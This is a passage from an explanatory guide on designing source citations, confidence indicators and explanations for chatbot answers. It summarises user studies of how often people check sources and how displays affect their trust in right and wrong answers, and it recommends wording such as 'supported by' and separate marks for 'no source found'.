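Readers seem to want something closer to the third version. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed design sketches to eight chatbot users. The users tended to prefer dropdowns to pop-ups, and they liked quoted excerpts because these made checking easier. In early sessions for *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people often read the evidence and ignored the system's verdict and explanation. They also wanted to know who had published the evidence, so the third version should give the website's name instead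 of "Passage 1".

Such a display can stay short if it shows details only when the user asks for them. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that reveal more detail in stages. Its participants opened more of the source papers with these citations than with a baseline that let them question a chatbot about the documents. With the baseline, they opened a median of two papers. When a chatbot calculates a figure, there may be no passage to quote. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) therefore compares citations with commented code snippets as ways to explain claims about data.

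### How often people open a source

In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. Records of what people do show much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used search pages collected in April 2025 and found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on just 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

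Experiments find higher rates, probably because participants know they are there to judge answers. The 12 students in Ouyang and Narechania's study checked most actively with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that participants hovered over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants clicked at least one source for 26% of the answers that came with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time they could.

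A builder should therefore assume that most readers will judge a reply by what they can see without clicking.

### When sources help people catch errors

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources keep people from accepting wrong answers. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the system.

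| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone moved people in the right direction both times. Explanations made them agree more whether or not the system was right, and adding one to the sources undid most of the protection. (Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

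When the system was wrong, people who clicked a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the clickers may have been more careful to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of the clickers' answers were wrong, even though the sources were better than those many chatbots supply: all were real and relevant, and most of their content was accurate.

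*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of evidence. Participants judged details, such as a study's location, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

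The people given three paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the whole article, and they were faster. The researchers suggest that people may still need the full text for more complex details. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so people might miss fewer errors if the model were told to argue both sides. But a chatbot that explains its own answer is usually justifying it too.

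### When sources raise trust anyway

Other experiments have found that citing a source can raise trust by itself. Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask ten questions of their own, and showed them GPT-4's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links left over from earlier participants' questions. On average, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five.

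People trusted the random citations less than the relevant ones. But each citation was only a number until the reader hovered over it, so anyone who didn't hover couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The difference presumably came from the few who checked, some of whom may then have distrusted later answers too. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Checking seems to remove the extra trust that a random citation brings, but people checked fewer than one answer in ten.

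In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but because the other links stayed the same, it doesn't show whether they would accept an answer whose links were all bad.

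Voting data fit the same pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who compared two chatbots' answers to questions they had asked. In a model fitted to the votes, a positive coefficient means that people preferred answers with more of a feature. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their statement and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. These figures come from roughly 800 conversations in which a language model judged the support. They are also correlations, so an answer with many irrelevant links may have won votes for some other reason. But more citations weren't a reliable sign of quality, since *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cites doesn't predict how accurate it is.

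These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people accepted wrong answers when good sources were one click away. Both Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer but didn't vary whether it was right, and more trust in a correct answer does no harm.

The studies suggest that sources help people catch errors when the sources are relevant and people read what they say. A marker alone slightly raises readers' trust, whatever the source says. The most worrying case would be a wrong answer with irrelevant links, and none of these studies measured how often people accept such an answer. The quotations in the third tram reply are a reasonable precaution because they show the evidence to people who would never click.

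### Explaining source, confidence and limits together

*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) tested a fuller display that gave the source of an answer, the system's confidence in the answer and a warning about its limitations. The 160 participants, all US crowd workers, each read short answers to ten questions.

The researchers wrote a good and a flawed version of every answer. The flawed ones contained factual errors, took one side or covered only part of the subject. The explanations were either accurate or "noisy". A noisy source was a passage on the general topic that didn't support the answer. Noisy confidence was low for good answers and high for flawed ones, and a noisy warning described an irrelevant problem. Confidence and warnings appeared either as text or as graphics, such as the signal bars on a phone. Sources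 always appeared as an expandable passage with the key parts highlighted. Two further conditions had no explanations, making ten conditions of 16 people each.

Participants rated every answer on 12 qualities, using a four-point scale, and rated the explanations at the end. Their ratings barely reflected the quality of the answers. Ratings of flawed answers differed significantly only on correctness, not on completeness, factuality or fairness, although the researchers had planted flaws of these kinds. Noisy explanations made answers seem slightly less useful. Participants noticed when the stated confidence didn't fit, but not when warnings were irrelevant, and none commented that a source failed to support its answer. Text and graphics did about equally well.

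The answers with no explanation got the highest usefulness ratings. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that explanations may clutter a reply or make people more critical of it. A builder who wants errors caught would want more critical readers, but a usefulness rating can't distinguish that effect from clutter. So a builder should test a display by recording which wrong answers people accept, as Kim and colleagues did, as well as asking whether people like it.

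Another problem with confidence statements is that people interpret them differently. Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked.

The same researchers then showed 5,151 US chatbot users a screenshot of one answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. They varied the indicator shown with the answer independently of whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, perceived accuracy was 3.77 out of 5 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the stated confidence affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Once people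 learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a difference, although trust fell further if the stated confidence had been high.

Marking individual statements avoids some of this ambiguity, but the mark needs a precise meaning. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with orange highlighting, which meant that Google had found either content that differed from the statement or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.16 points lower in the highlighting group than among people who saw plain answers, and lower still when an answer had orange highlighting but no green. The fall may have been appropriate, because the researchers had put orange on claims with conflicting evidence online. The 1881 sentence, however, is true and only lacks a source among the retrieved pages. "No source found" and "conflicting source found" should therefore be separate marks.

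### Saying only what the builder measured

Many readers take a citation as an account of how the chatbot got its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and one said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, that inference would have been wrong even for the relevant citations. The researchers found those links by searching Google after GPT-4 had written its answer, so the pages were not part of its input. Such a link could accurately be labelled "supported by" but not "based on".

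The wording can follow from whichever test the builder has run:

| What the builder knows | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| The software gave the model this page | "Retrieved for this question" |
| A support check found that the page states the fact | "Supported by this page" |
| The answer changed in repeated runs without the page | "Without this page, the answer usually changed" |
| The log shows that the parent's remark supplied a search term | "Found by searching for trams, which you mentioned" |
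| No retrieved page states the fact | "No source found in the pages retrieved" |

"Based on" implies both support and influence, so using it requires at least the second and third rows, for the specific reply and not just for the system on average. Rerunning every answer several times would be impractical for most chatbots, so "supported by" is the better default for them. A label like "from the model's training" is riskier than "no source found" because it gives an origin that may be untested.

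Careful wording won't help if readers don't notice the difference. People interpreted the word "confidence" in many ways, so a builder should ask a few users what they think "supported by" means before relying on the phrase.

### Spoken replies

All these experiments used text on a screen. A voice assistant has no markers to click or passages to expand, and the listener can't glance back at an earlier sentence. Reading out a web address after every statement would make the reply hard to follow.

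In a spoken reply, the builder can name the source in the sentence where it matters most and leave the rest for a follow-up question or a message to the parent's phone. For example, the chatbot could say, "The museum's website lists it as open on Mondays. Children under seven get in free, so your six-year-old won't need a ticket." This assumes that both passages came from the museum's site. Any warning has to come before the statement it applies to, because a listener may stop paying attention after hearing the fact. The sentence about 1881 would need a warning, but the reply could leave that sentence out because the parent didn't ask about the history of trams.
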